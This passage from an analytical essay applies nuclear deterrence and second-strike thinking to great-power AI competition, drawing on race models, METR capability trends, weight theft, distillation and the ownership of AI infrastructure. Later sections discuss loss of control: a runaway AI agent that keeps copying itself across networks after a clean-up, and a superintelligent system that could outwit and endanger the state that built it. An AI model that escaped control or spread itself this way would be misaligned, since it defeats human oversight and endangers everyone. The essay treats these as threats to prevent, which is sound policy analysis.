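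The most doubtful assumption is that if one country waits, the other will deploy. If there is some chance that the rival would also wait, leaving both with no gain or loss, then a worse disaster does encourage restraint. When the prize is 60 and *D* is 100, waiting is better if that chance is above 40 percent. When *D* is 1,000, the chance only has to be above 4 percent.

Other researchers reach similar conclusions. Tan cites a 2025 RAND model by Lisa Abraham and two colleagues, in which cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the model describes countries that have not yet started racing. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman describe a "trust dilemma", in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. Tan's result is therefore a good description of two governments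 that no longer expect restraint from each other, but it does little to prove that governments must lose that expectation.

### Would the advantage be sudden?

A lead in AI may bring gains too slowly and unevenly to be decisive, which is the best reply to the fear of falling behind. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military power and could also undermine nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up with their own projects. Mazarr, who expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, adds that fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportional gains. Iskander Rehman, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that electricity and the internet took years or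 decades to spread through economies.

These arguments rest on history and general principles. Data from 2026 give some direct evidence on the pace of progress, but that evidence is mixed.

In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). They report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

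There are several reasons to be cautious about treating this as the start of a runaway lead. METR's estimate ranges from about four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Two broad indexes of what models can do show no matching change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text. He also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

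The acceleration may also be a one-off. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and unused computing power almost all at once. If so, the loss should soon fall more slowly again.

Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes models useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn by trial and error. Anthropic's chief science officer also writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Models could therefore improve rapidly while the loss stays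 almost unchanged.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes people. The time horizon has doubled about as fast as the attacker's AI in the example above. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for models released since 2024. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that several alternative methods changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, though the horizons themselves were much less certain.

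An AI time horizon eight times as long doesn't make a country eight times as powerful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Real work is also harder than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's measure with data from inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

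These figures all show how fast the leading models are improving, but a planner also needs to know whether rivals are being left behind. The evidence on that is more reassuring. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reports that OpenAI's progress on one capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. OpenAI pulled ahead after its speed-up, and Anthropic caught up and took the lead after its own. The two companies made a similar advance about a year apart.

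The measured gap between American and Chinese models narrowed and then widened, partly because the tests changed. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), it averaged 10 to 15 percent over the year before June 2026, when it reached 6 percent. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. At the end of that month, the testing company Artificial Analysis made its index harder, with more realistic software and research tasks. The best Chinese model now scores 47 and the best American one 65. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models leading again?"), the Chinese entrepreneur Qi (2026) notes that a Kimi model that ranked fourth in the world on the old index fell well down the new one. Qi thinks the harder tests may have exposed a gap that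 was already there.

Qi also suspects a newer cause, the leading companies' use of AI to build better AI. This could turn a steady lead into a growing one, because the company with the best models would also do the fastest research. Some new training methods only help in very large training runs, which might slow this process. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the slowdown to be small, but bases this on a guess about how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

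So far, rivals have mostly stayed within reach of the leader, which is much closer to the constant gap than to the eightfold one. But these are peacetime figures, and a country that had just lost most of its data centres would find it much harder to copy its rival's advances. If AI takes over most AI research, a lead of a few months could also matter much more than it does today.

If one country's lead grew quickly in every field and also overcame nuclear deterrence, the comparison with a second strike would fail, because the victim would have nothing left that could hurt the attacker. The evidence doesn't show that happening, but since early 2026 it has become harder to rule out. If the lead stays limited, the comparison still works, but more has to survive. The attacked country needs both saved copies of its model and the researchers, chips and electricity to build the next one.

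### Ten sites with one flaw

Suppose a country runs its most important AI systems at ten sites, each with an even chance of surviving an attack. If the sites fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 99.9 percent. If there is also a 20 percent chance that all ten share a flaw that lets the attacker disable them together, the chance that at least one survives falls to about 80 percent, and building more sites barely raises it.

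| Sites | If failures are independent | With a 20 percent chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 79.9% |
| 20 | 99.9999% | Just under 80% |
| 10, split evenly between two unrelated designs, each with its own 20 percent chance of a flaw | 99.9% | 94.9% |

Shared weaknesses are a worse problem for software than for nuclear forces. An attack that works on one copy of a program will usually work on every copy, whereas finding one submarine doesn't reveal another of the same class, because they are in different places. An attacker can also often buy the same program and practise on it in private, but nobody can rehearse an attack on a submarine fleet. Nuclear forces do have some shared weaknesses, which is why the United States wanted its submarines, bombers and land-based missiles to survive in different ways.

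The remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to use two unrelated designs. This raises the chance of survival to about 95 percent with the same ten sites, as long as the designs don't depend on the same chips or the same piece of free software.

Software can sometimes be repaired after an attack, whereas a missile destroyed in its silo is gone for good. If an attack exploits a shared flaw without destroying any machines, engineers can write one repair and install it everywhere, so a country that can keep essential services running by hand for a few days may get all ten sites back. This difference doesn't invalidate the comparison, but it makes the number of sites a poor measure of how well a country is protected.

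### When the attacker takes a copy

A nuclear planner worries about losing weapons, but an AI planner also has to worry that someone will copy a model while its owner still has it. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to make the plutonium and test its own bomb. Thieves who copy a model's weights can use the model as soon as they have enough chips to run it, and the owner may notice nothing because the original still works.

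A rival may not even need the weights, because it can put many questions to someone else's model and train its own on the answers, a method known as distillation. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Analysts told Osmonbekov that this wasn't the only explanation for China's progress. Qi writes that American companies are now trying to stop their models' abilities from spreading in this way, which would force Chinese developers to rely more on their own methods.

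Theft does more harm to defences than to deterrent threats. If a country protects its networks with an AI model and a rival steals it, the rival can test attacks against its copy until it finds one the model fails to detect. Every installation of that model is then exposed to the same attack. By contrast, a thief who stole a missile would not learn where the others were hidden.

Copying can also help a country that has fallen behind catch up. A government that wants to be sure of recovering from a rival's breakthrough therefore has some interest in breakthroughs being hard to keep secret, though it would prefer to keep its own secret.

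The comparison holds despite this difference too, but the goal is both to have a working model after an attack and to keep the attacker from getting it. Spare copies make theft harder to prevent. A country can reduce the damage from theft by replacing its defensive models regularly, so that a stolen copy soon goes out of date.

### An attack without an explosion

In 1949 American and British weather aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test. Some senior American officials at first refused to believe even this evidence. Rehman uses the case to show that a rival's superintelligence would be much harder to detect, because it would leave no such trace. Rehman expects governments to recognise it only gradually, and perhaps well after the fact.

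The use of AI could be just as unclear. A rival might spend months feeding false data into a company's systems so that its models slowly become less reliable. The victim might never be sure that this was an attack, or who was behind it. Even if it found out, a proportionate response would be hard to identify. Doing the same to the rival's companies might be too slow to have any effect, and firing missiles would be far too severe.

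Deterrence by threat of punishment can fail when the victim is unlikely to identify the attacker and retaliate. Suppose a successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker and has a 90 percent chance of working, so it is worth 9 on average. Retaliation would inflict a loss of 50, but there is only a 15 percent chance that the victim will identify the attacker and act, so the expected loss is 7.5 and the attack is still worthwhile. If better protection cut the attack's chance of working to 60 percent, its average value would fall to 6, and the same threat would deter it.

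Protection works even against an unknown attacker. Mazarr wants countries to keep many different ways to retaliate, so that an attacker can't expect to escape all of them. This variety would also make it easier to choose a proportionate reply, but it would not help a government that doesn't know whom to punish. So for small or hidden attacks, the nuclear idea of guaranteed retaliation mostly fails, but the idea of being able to absorb an attack still works.

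### Who owns what has to survive?

The US Air Force could move its bombers once it accepted RAND's advice because it controlled them. No government department can reorganise the American AI industry in the same way, because private companies own most of the data centres and models and employ most of the engineers.

Rehman lists several consequences. Commercial laboratories are easier to spy on and sabotage than secure government sites. A company might make a discovery of military importance without the government knowing, or refuse to share a technology in a crisis. It might even hack a foreign competitor on its own initiative and start a conflict that its government didn't want. A foreign government might think attacking a company is less serious than attacking the state. Rehman suggests that the United States could announce in advance which laboratories it would treat as off limits.

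The number of companies also matters. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones. An attack that disabled one of three equal companies would remove a third of a country's capacity, while losing one of thirty would remove about 3 percent. China's companies are individually weaker, but its industry may be harder to disable, unless many of the companies build on the same freely available models and share their flaws.

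Governments have taken over private assets in emergencies. Abraham Lincoln nationalised the American telegraph network during the Civil War, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 might allow a president to make AI companies support a war effort. But a government can only take over what already exists, so emergency powers won't produce a backup site in time if no company has built one.

The solution is for the government to strike a bargain with AI companies in advance. Rehman describes a proposal by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre in which companies would give the government early access to new models and a better view of their work. In return, they might get intelligence about foreign threats, favourable access to cloud computing, or government land with its own power supply. Whether companies would accept these terms is a political question that doesn't affect whether a well-protected AI industry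 would help a country survive.

### An opponent with nothing to lose

Deterrence requires an opponent that values something and can understand a threat to it. Rehman points out that even a doomsday machine that went off by accident, the most frightening idea of the Cold War, was only a crude object. AI safety requires controlling people, as nuclear security ultimately does, but also controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

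Threats would probably not work on such a system, and attacking it could make things worse. Rehman warns that a rival that feeds false data to an advanced AI could damage the safeguards that keep the AI under control. A government that retaliated this way against another country's AI might turn an enemy's weapon into a danger to everyone. Nuclear powers might eventually agree not to attack certain AI systems for this reason.

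Riding out an attack also works only if the attack ends. A nuclear attack ends when the attacker runs out of missiles, but software can keep copying itself. Suppose a runaway AI agent has 10,000 copies and a clean-up removes 99 percent of them. If the remaining 100 double every day, there will be more than 10,000 again within a week. Networks therefore have to stay disconnected until engineers have found nearly every copy or fixed the flaw that lets the agent spread.

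Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the survival of the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. They add that the risk of losing control is thought to be highest during the rapid growth in capability needed for such an advantage. A government that believes superintelligence would be powerful enough to make its rivals helpless must therefore accept that it would also be powerful enough to endanger its owner.

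Second-strike doctrine offers no way to deter an AI system like this. Isolated networks and manual controls would still help in a limited incident, but if the damage could be permanent and worldwide, safety would depend on preventing the loss of control.

### Defences that a rival can't see

A submarine can be hidden and still deter, because the opponent knows that it exists and roughly what it can do, but not where it is. Many cyber defences are harder to split into a public part and a secret part. If a country reveals how it detects intruders, the intruders can change their methods. If it reveals nothing, a rival may assume that the country's defences are weak and attack, or assume that the country is secretly preparing an attack of its own.

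Boasting doesn't solve this, because a country with weak defences would make the same claims. A government needs evidence that a poorly defended country couldn't produce. For instance, it could invite foreign observers to watch a city run its water supply without computers for two weeks, which would show that the fallback works without revealing how the city detects hackers. Similarly, when OpenAI published its pretraining loss, it gave competitors a clearer idea of how good its models were but didn't tell them how to build one.

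It may be harder to show that an AI system is purely defensive. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need extensive access to a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through special hardware or digital watermarks that others could check. Companies might join to win government contracts or to keep access to valuable markets. But a state planning a surprise would have a strong reason to leave the mark off.

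Openness can also backfire. In Tan's model, proof that a rival is years from AGI lets the leader slow down and make its system safer, but proof that the leader is about to succeed may push the rival to deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid losing. Inspections would therefore calm both sides early in a race but might alarm them near the end.

A defence protects a country even if no rival knows about it. Rehman adds that uncertainty may encourage arms races and aggressive spying, but may also make a first strike less tempting, since an attacker can't be sure what will work. Strong defences are therefore still worth building in secret, but a government that also wants them to deter or reassure has to decide which results it can safely show.
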